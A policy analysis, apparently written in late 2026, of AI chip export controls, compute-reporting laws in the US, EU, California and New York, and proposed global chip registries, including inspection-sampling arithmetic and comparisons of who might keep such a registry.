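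Negotiators softened one part of the act. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would let them do it with American permission. This would do less damage to ASML's earnings but intrude more on Dutch sovereignty, because a ban would have applied equally to everyone, whereas Washington would decide on a permit each time a Dutch engineer travelled to China to service a machine.

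The House passed its defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Beijing was already objecting to plans to add the three chip measures, which it called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the leaders of the two houses needed. The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, and both houses still had to vote on it before it went to the president, who could stop the chip measures only by vetoing the whole defence bill.

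American opponents want the chip provisions removed from the NDAA and debated separately. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Chipmakers have tens of billions of dollars in possible Chinese sales at stake. Some of the provisions' loudest supporters, AI developers such as Anthropic, also have a commercial interest because they compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips.

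Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three measures, said her third reason was that she wants a tag on any chip that leaves the country, so that officials can tell where it goes. Jim Banks, the Republican who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, challenged Huang more sharply at a Senate hearing on 3 December, saying Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang also acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which is the main argument for the Chip Security Act.

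### Beijing's gate

China's government treated American plans to track chips as a threat well before any of them became law. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to control or spy on a device. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and American experts' statements that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

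Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. Khawam thinks it was probably protecting domestic chipmakers and pressing for better American chips, despite its stated security concerns. Beijing also told large technology companies to pause their H200 orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well, so H200 sales now needed permission from both governments. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under its American licences and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its most recent quarter.

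Whatever its motives, Beijing had found a real problem for a global chip registry. Location verification helps a registry stay accurate only if chip owners leave it switched on. If the location reports go to Nvidia or BIS, Beijing has a good reason to forbid them, and Chinese companies have an official excuse to buy from Huawei.

### The Dutch government and Nexperia

The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes cheap, simple components that carmakers use by the thousand. The intervention had nothing to do with AI chips. The United States had put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which would have included Nexperia.

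On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before. It let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. He said he feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and gave an administrator Wingtech's voting rights. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the new US restrictions. Karremans denied that he had acted under American pressure.

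The Chinese commerce ministry responded within days. On 4 October it banned exports from the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where Nexperia cuts and packages most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some shipments again in November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, although the court's measures against the chief executive remained.

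Karremans could quickly take control of the company's board in Nijmegen, but he had no power over the factory in Dongguan that its products had to pass through. A host government that seized a chip registry might have the same difficulty if the registry's inspectors, or the data centres they visited, were in countries that objected.

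## 2023 to 2026: who receives reports on large AI training runs

An export licence records where a company sent its chips, but not what the buyer does with them. Since 2023, several governments have tried to find that out through compute reporting, which requires developers or data centres to tell an authority about large training runs or large clusters of chips. The information reported varies between schemes, and penalties for failing to report range from $10,000 to a share of a company's worldwide revenue.

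| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers training above 10^26 FLOP; owners of the largest clusters | Current and planned training runs, security measures, safety tests; size and location of clusters | BIS | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models above 10^25 FLOP in the EU | That a model has crossed the threshold or will; serious incidents | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
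| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety incidents; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for the larger developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Safety incidents; who owns the company | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

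Only the American order and the EU law require notice of the training run. California and New York use training compute to decide which companies their laws cover, but require reports about other things.

### How long a reportable run takes

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. That share is realistic because chips spend much of a run waiting for data. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

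The developer can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

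An authority could compare the two estimates, but the company supplies all the numbers in both. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent way to check reported compute or discover unreported runs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement with their developers. Ansari also reports that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, raising a threshold tenfold gives a regulator about twenty months before as many companies exceed the new threshold as exceeded the old one.

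### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, basing its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president prepare American industry to supply the military and obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the industrial base can do.

BIS runs such studies, so the reports went to the same office that licenses chip exports. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing large models. In September it proposed replacing the survey with a regular reporting requirement (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would email BIS about any run above 10^26 operations that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about how they protected the run and the finished model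 against theft, who owned the model, and the results of safety tests. Companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that it had none to report.

The duty also covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast connections between machines. That peak is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. At 40 percent of the peak, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so BIS would have heard about any cluster able to complete a reportable run in about a month.

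BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It had to justify its questions on defence grounds. It argued that makers of weapons and military software would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. That argument is easier to accept for a count of companies and clusters than for detailed safety tests of a commercial chatbot, but no court ruled on it.

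The answers would have been confidential unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. A foreign company whose secrets were in the file would have had to trust every future president not to release them. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission said the order's provisions reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development abroad.

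Biden also told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies that would show which foreigners were training models on rented American machines. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024. They would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Ansari treats these checks as a working precedent, but Commerce never finished the rule under Biden.

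A customer could also avoid the checks by splitting a run among several providers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Someone would still have to add up the counts from different providers and keep the combined record.

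President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. This removed the instruction behind the reporting rule, which BIS had taken more than ten months to propose. The quarterly reports had never begun. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024.

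A final rule might have lasted a little longer, because agencies usually need a formal process to repeal one. But it would not have helped much if BIS had stopped enforcing it, as it later did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the reports again if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force, though that president's successor could cancel them just as quickly.

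### Notification in the European Union

In the EU, the duty comes from legislation that the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, so no single official can cancel it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition matters for the largest companies because, with 100,000 chips, the run in the example would take under three days. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, the developer could notify the Commission after the training had ended.

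The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can decide that a smaller model does. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The Commission therefore holds the records and can block a model, and it shares rule-making with the legislature. But its power to block applies to the EU market, so an American lab that kept a powerful model for its own use in California could argue that it had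 no obligations to the Commission.

Incident reporting has already proved weak. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the Commission about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law counts as a serious incident may be part of the explanation. A company can rely on its own reading of such a definition for a long time, whereas the 10^25 threshold for training compute leaves less room for interpretation. However, the threshold stays the same as training runs grow unless the Commission changes it. Researchers whom Ansari cites have recommended 10^26 with regular reviews.

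### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after Trump's revocation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover some of the models that the EU's law may not cover.

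Most of the information California's SB 53 requires goes to the public rather than to an agency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a frontier-model bill in 2026. None of these measures gives a state advance notice of a training run or the power to stop one.

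CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law largely mirror what companies were already doing. Still, a company that breaks its published framework violates SB 53. The attorney general enforces the act and can also use other laws. On 15 November 2026 he sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

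### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override these state laws, and Republicans have tried several times to get it to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans wanted to attach a new measure to the annual defence bill. They dropped that plan, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

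The most serious attempt at a federal law so far is the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would override state laws for three years and make the California, New York and Illinois requirements federal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the bill would also make CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, permanent in law, under a director chosen by the commerce secretary.

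Under the draft, private "independent verification organizations" would check companies' safety work, and a state attorney general could opt in to receive all the non-public information that companies must provide. State and federal attorneys general would share enforcement so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure", in the words of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). If a president lost interest, as happened in January 2025, California would still have the reports and could sue. The disadvantage is that dozens of offices might then hold the same confidential information.

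Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it displaces so much state law (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal.

Congress had not passed the draft by early December 2026, and the state laws remain in force. Democrats, who want to regulate AI, will take control of both houses in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a political scientist who expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

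### Compute spent on running models

All four laws count the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. That made more sense when a model's abilities were mostly settled by the end of training. Developers now get better answers by letting a model work through a problem at length or by running many copies of it together, and neither adds to the training total.

Running a model can take a lot of compute, because each token requires about two operations for each parameter in use. A company that produces a trillion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^23 operations daily and reaches 10^25 in fifty days, even if the model's training stayed below every threshold in the table. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, to get much of the large model's ability for far less compute. It is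 hard to settle how much of the large model's training should count towards the small one.

Counting hardware avoids some of this, because a cluster has the same capacity whether its owner uses it to train models or run them. The 2023 order's cluster reports would therefore have stayed useful for longer than its model reports. BIS's November 2026 rule on Chinese companies renting chips abroad also measures a data centre's capacity, as do proposals to track individual chips.

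### What Epoch AI can measure without legal powers

Governments know less about that hardware than one might expect, and BIS has relied on private research. It used a survey of large models by Epoch AI as its source when it wrote in 2024 that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from what manufacturers tell investors, along with prices and analysts' reports. It divides revenue by price to get the number of chips. For data centres it uses satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and the amount indicates how much heat a building has to shed, and therefore how much power it can use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts with its servers and cooling, which is difficult to hide.

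Outsiders have much more trouble finding out what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that they cannot tell AI training from weather simulation or financial modelling by power use alone, and that nobody has published an error rate for guesses based on it. Small training runs do not stand out at all. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used an average of 150 kilowatts during training, about a thousandth of what the large cluster would draw. Satellite images cannot show that a Chinese company has rented half of a Malaysian data centre. If a developer publishes neither its chip-hours nor its model's size, Epoch AI has to infer the training total from indirect evidence.

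Cloud companies could fill many of these gaps from their billing records, which already show who used which chips and for how long. Researchers have also identified AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. They did not systematically test this on customers trying to disguise their work, whom a regulator would most want to find.

Epoch AI works mostly from public information, which gives it some protection from governments. A government that seized its files would learn little, and no customs office or manufacturer has to act on its figures. Epoch could lose that protection if companies began to give it confidential records.

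### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, independent people with access similar to an employee's. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his reason. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

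The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that encouraged similar steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November, and outlines a law that would require such access. As Stanton describes the plan, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and share the sensitive findings with evaluators or regulators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release or even a training run. This would add a checkpoint before training, which none of the laws in the table has.

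David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb such fixed costs but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses use. Anthropic does have a commercial interest. In September, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

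The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which companies Congress decides to cover. Amodei's proposal is for frontier models, and a law that copied California's $500 million revenue test would exempt a start-up with little revenue. Reporting also takes little time, about 330 hours a year per company on BIS's 2024 estimate for 15 companies. Permanent evaluators and licensed tests would be a much greater burden, and a threshold based on compute alone would cover smaller companies as chips became cheaper.

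The evaluators could also become dependent on the companies. A lab that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave, much as Iran did with the IAEA's inspectors. A law requiring access would remove that option, but if the labs still chose and paid their evaluators, they might not rehire one who reported too much. Amodei agrees with his critics that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that doesn't follow them could put the public at risk. Under his outline, the government could license outside testers, but the outline doesn't specify who would appoint the embedded evaluators.

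## 2023 to 2026: proposals for a chip registry and how one would work

Compute-reporting laws depend on figures that AI developers supply about their own work. A chip registry would give regulators a way to check those figures. For example, a developer with access to only 5,000 registered chips could not have finished a training run in a month if doing so takes 50,000. Researchers have published several registry designs since 2023, and they agree more on what a registry should record than on who should run it.

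### One chip from the factory to the shredder

Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan to Nvidia's design, and a cloud company in Malaysia ends up owning it. The chip's registry record would begin with an identifier. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically or through software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adding a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny accidental differences between chips to give each one a unique fingerprint. How to add one cheaply without harming the chip was an open question.

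TSMC would report to the registry how many chips it had made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors compare the registry with the factory's production logs, sometimes in surprise audits. If the logs showed 10,000 chips and the registry 9,000, TSMC would have to explain the difference. The factory ships whole wafers, silicon discs that each carry many chips, to a packaging company, which would also have to record the chips that failed its tests. If anything disappeared along the way, Shavit proposes that the most recent holder be responsible.

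When Nvidia sold the chip, it would report the sale and the buyer would confirm it. Auditors could then compare the entry with the export licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. If the invoice listed 1,000 chips and the warehouse had logged 992, either somebody had miscounted or eight chips were missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such paperwork checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge documents. US officials can already see exporters' shipping declarations, but these show everything a customer has received, which may be more than it still has.

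Resale is harder to track. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. American rules hold Nvidia responsible for a reseller's conduct only if Nvidia knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, or ignored signs of it. The foreign reseller is also liable, but BIS may be unable to read its records without help from the reseller's government.

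A proposed non-profit called OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database) would require the buyer to confirm every transfer, so a seller could not remove chips from its own record by naming a company that had never agreed to buy them. OHGOOD would also verify each account holder's identity and ask who ultimately owns the company, which could expose a buyer that was secretly part of a blacklisted group.

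If the Malaysian company then rents the chip to an AI developer for three months, the owner does not change, so a registry that lists only owners would not show the rental. Under the OHGOOD design, the cloud company would report the rental within about seven days of its start. Auditors could check these reports against the cloud company's billing records and spot, for example, a customer that had paid for 500,000 chip-hours but appeared in the registry with 50,000. Cloud companies also rent chips by the hour, so recording every rental could produce far more entries than recording every sale. OHGOOD would record less detail for low-risk rentals.

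If the company moved the chip to another data centre, it would report the new address. A trusted server could check the chip's general area by timing its reply to a signal, as BIS suggested in 2025 for approved data centres. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. That can often confirm the country, but to confirm the building, an inspector has to read serial numbers and compare them with the data centre's inventory. Timing checks also reveal little about chips that are still in crates or warehouses and haven't been switched on.

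A chip that breaks down also stops replying, so the registry would need another way to confirm the failure. It could use the manufacturer's repair records. An owner that reported far more failures than others with the same model would be an obvious candidate for inspection.

Owners usually sell old chips instead of destroying them. The main exceptions are security-conscious organisations such as intelligence agencies, which are the least likely to let an inspector watch. A registry could ask for proof of destruction, but for these owners it might have to accept a government's word. Shavit proposes investigating any owner that reports many chips damaged beyond recognition.

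### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Nobody could inspect every AI chip in the world, but inspecting a random sample can reveal missing chips. Suppose a share *f* of registered chips is not where the registry lists them. A randomly chosen chip is in its listed place with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* chips in a sample are in place with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The sample therefore finds at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

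If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 percent are missing, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. In general, inspectors need about three divided by the missing share. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 3,000 checks work about as well for 15 million chips as for one million.

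Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three inspectors could do 3,000 checks in a year. But those checks would only establish whether chips were missing somewhere in the world. To get the same assurance about each of 100 owners separately, the registry would need 300,000 checks and about 300 inspectors, slightly more than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

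Even 0.1 percent is a lot of computing power. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so 0.1 percent would be at least 15,000. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days. As the world's stock grows, inspectors have to detect a smaller percentage to find the same number of missing chips.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip at random from the whole list. Visiting a few data centres and checking many chips at each would be cheaper but can be much less effective. Suppose that one of 1,000 equally sized data centres has lost all its chips, which is 0.1 percent of the total. Inspectors who checked 3,000 chips chosen at random from the list would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If they instead chose 30 data centres at random and checked 100 chips in each, they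 would have only a 3 percent chance of visiting the one with the missing chips.

It also assumes that owners get no warning. If an owner knew in advance which chips the inspectors would ask for, it could prepare for the visit, and a clean result would mean much less. Surprise visits abroad would need the host government's cooperation, which the IAEA lost in Iran. As another option, Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to send back particular chips at short notice.

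Honest mistakes also create gaps. If 1 percent of the entries were out of date, 300 checks would probably find at least one gap even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would need more than 100,000 checks to detect, from the number of gaps alone, that another 0.1 percent of the chips had disappeared. They would do better to trace each gap to its cause, which is practical only if the registry is accurate enough to keep the number of gaps small.

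Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check to find forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory, and inspectors would need to find at least one chip that had taken part in the run. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips or take longer. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. A run one-thirtieth the size would require about thirty times as many checks.

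A registry could also send inspectors wherever a location check or a document looked wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining constant timing checks with on-site visits reserved for risky exports and anomalies. Targeted visits would probably find more gaps than random ones. But inspectors could not use the results to estimate how many chips were missing overall, so they would still need some random visits.

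### Who would keep the registry

Researchers' views on who should control the registry mostly depend on what they want it to do. Those who want rival governments to trust it propose giving it to an international body, while those who want to stop smuggling would leave it with the United States and its allies.

| Proposal | Who would keep the record | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Prove that nobody has run a forbidden training run |
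| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Not specified; companies would report to a ledger that auditors could inspect | Find out who has how much compute |
| OHGOOD | An international non-profit | Identify who could train high-risk models |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and its allies | Keep advanced chips from countries without approved AI rules |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international technical body | Make it possible to pause AI development |
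| Draft treaty on superintelligence | A technical body overseen by the United States and China | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence |
| Avellar and Grunewald | BIS, helped by exporters and accredited auditors | Enforce US export controls |

Avellar and Grunewald's scheme would be the easiest to start, because BIS already has the export filings. Companies would upload licences, inventories and shipping records to a BIS website, where AI language models could do much of the document review. The scheme would check exports but would not keep a continuous history of every chip. BIS could expand it into a registry by requiring all large foreign owners to keep inventories, as approved data centres already must. The Chip Security Act would authorise such a registry for exported chips.

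BIS would need help to run the registry. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would close the agency's resource gap. They would give much of the work to exporters and independent auditors, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would expand in four phases. Members would start with chip identifiers and a registry, then add random audits, and later require security features on the chips. In the last phase, they would stop selling advanced chips to countries that did not meet an international agency's safety standards. Countries would have a reason to join because they could not rely on stockpiled chips for long.

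The agreement's registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover a large share of the world's AI chips at little cost, but would miss Huawei's chips. Nvidia could report its sales to smaller cloud companies, but the six might not know what those smaller companies did with the chips.

OHGOOD is the only proposal in the table that names a non-profit to hold the registry. The registry's entries would be public by default, partly because secrecy would make it easier to hide dangerous uses of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious and raises the questions of how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information and whether small owners could be exempt. Defining the covered chips narrowly would help with privacy, since advanced AI chips are fewer than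 one in 400,000 chips, but it would do less for a cloud company that wanted to keep its purchases from competitors.

OHGOOD also proposes paying owners to report their chips, since few would find reporting convenient. A manufacturer would pay a deposit on each new chip, for example 5 percent of its price, and the registry would repay it to the chip's current owner in five annual instalments. For a $40,000 chip, each instalment would be $400. This is a modest reward for one chip, but an owner of 100,000 chips would lose $40 million a year if it let its entries lapse. Registry staff could also check entries whose instalments went unclaimed. The scheme would work only if manufacturers agreed to pay the deposits or a government required them to.

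Al Ramiah and colleagues would separate keeping the registry from enforcing it. Their international technical body would set standards, maintain the registry and publish warnings, but might have no formal power over governments. National customs agencies would seize undeclared chips, and suppliers could withhold firmware updates. The international body would thus keep the record and make some of the rules, while governments and companies would control access to chips.

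The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, goes furthest. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that total, so a group within the limit would be of little use for a banned run.

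A division of the treaty's technical body would track chips from the factory onwards. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could recall the body's director-general only by consensus, so the United States could not remove a director-general if China objected. Taiwan has chip factories but might not be able to sign the treaty. As a precedent, the drafters point to the IAEA, which already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

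The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Since then, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have signed a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason why a registry might be one of those tools. A country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so it will want proof that its rivals have slowed too, and monitoring a slowdown requires largely the same systems as monitoring a halt. Barnett helped write the draft treaty, so this is not independent support for it. The letter is better evidence that the idea has spread, but its signatories cannot commit any government to opening its data centres.

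### What is ready and what would take years

A registry would be fairly easy to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of recording chips' owners and locations as high and expects it to take less than a year. Ansari, who sorted twenty hardware measures by readiness, puts registries in the second of four categories, for measures that need engineering work but no fundamental research. Physical inspections, analysis of trade data and the use of cloud companies' billing records are in the top category because governments could use them now.

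Opinions differ more on location checks. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen trusted servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Avellar and Grunewald also think it could be ready in about a year. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, secure on-chip location checks will probably take at least two years.

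These estimates are for different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which an imperfect check can do. The two-year estimate is for a treaty that a government might spend billions of dollars trying to evade. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secret key that could identify it in a location check, but it is unclear how well the chip protects that key from a capable state. Software checks are therefore probably good enough to help BIS enforce export controls, but not for the United States and China to verify each other's compliance with a treaty.

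Even a perfect location check would not reveal what the chip was computing. Meters built into chips could count their operations, but Ansari reports that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a faster option, sealing existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor. A version limited to location checks might take one to two years to develop, plus another year to produce and install. Installation would require finding every chip and giving technicians physical access to it.

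Finding chips that companies have already sold may be the hardest part of building a registry. Millions of AI chips were in use before anybody kept a central record, and Barnett thinks new production would be much easier to track. A registry of new chips would gradually cover most of the world's computing power as owners replaced old hardware, but it would miss older chips still in use if governments wanted to enforce a treaty within the next few years.

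Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on only a few. Older, unregistered chips would remain useful for running a finished model long after they were too few or too slow for the largest training runs. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s also restricts training much more effectively than use. Barnett therefore wants restrictions in place before anyone trains a model that governments would need to contain.

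Ansari sees another deadline in how long chip manufacturing will stay concentrated. The concentration makes it practical to count chips at the factory today, but it may not last the five and a half to eight years it would take for built-in meters to be developed and become common. A factory count can start without waiting for the meters, and every year without a count adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

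## Who should hold a chip registry: the candidates compared

ICANN is the obvious model for a non-state chip registry, but chip owners would lack the incentive to register that domain name owners have. Most users cannot reach a domain name that is missing from the shared system, while an AI chip works equally well whether or not it is listed.

### Why chip owners would not register on their own

A domain-name registry also settles disputes over which company holds a name, since two companies cannot both use the same one. Chip owners do not have this dispute, because only one company can have a particular chip in its data centre, and it can prove this by showing the chip.

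In February 2026 Mark Datysgeld, commenting under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, argued that capturing the domain-name system was feasible because everyone needs "a single canonical root". He saw no equivalent for AI models, since anyone can copy an open model and run it independently. He mentioned the supply of compute as a possible chokepoint, but doubted that any chokepoint in AI would become impossible to get round. His doubts apply less to chip factories, since chips are much harder to copy than models. They apply more to a registry, because owners can avoid it by not registering their chips.

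A few owners would benefit from being listed. Some cloud companies borrow against their chips, and a lender might want to know that the same chips do not already secure another loan. But this benefit attracts companies with nothing to hide. A registry meant to catch smugglers or secret training runs has to include owners who strongly want to stay off it.

Governments could compel those owners by law, or sellers could make registration a condition of something the owners want. Access to new chips is probably the strongest incentive. Most large customers need new chips every few years, and a manufacturer could refuse to sell to those whose old chips were missing from the registry. Repairs and software updates are a weaker incentive, because an owner may find another repair shop or keep running old software. Faster export licences help only buyers who need a licence, and the big American cloud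 companies don't need one for most of the chips they install in the United States.

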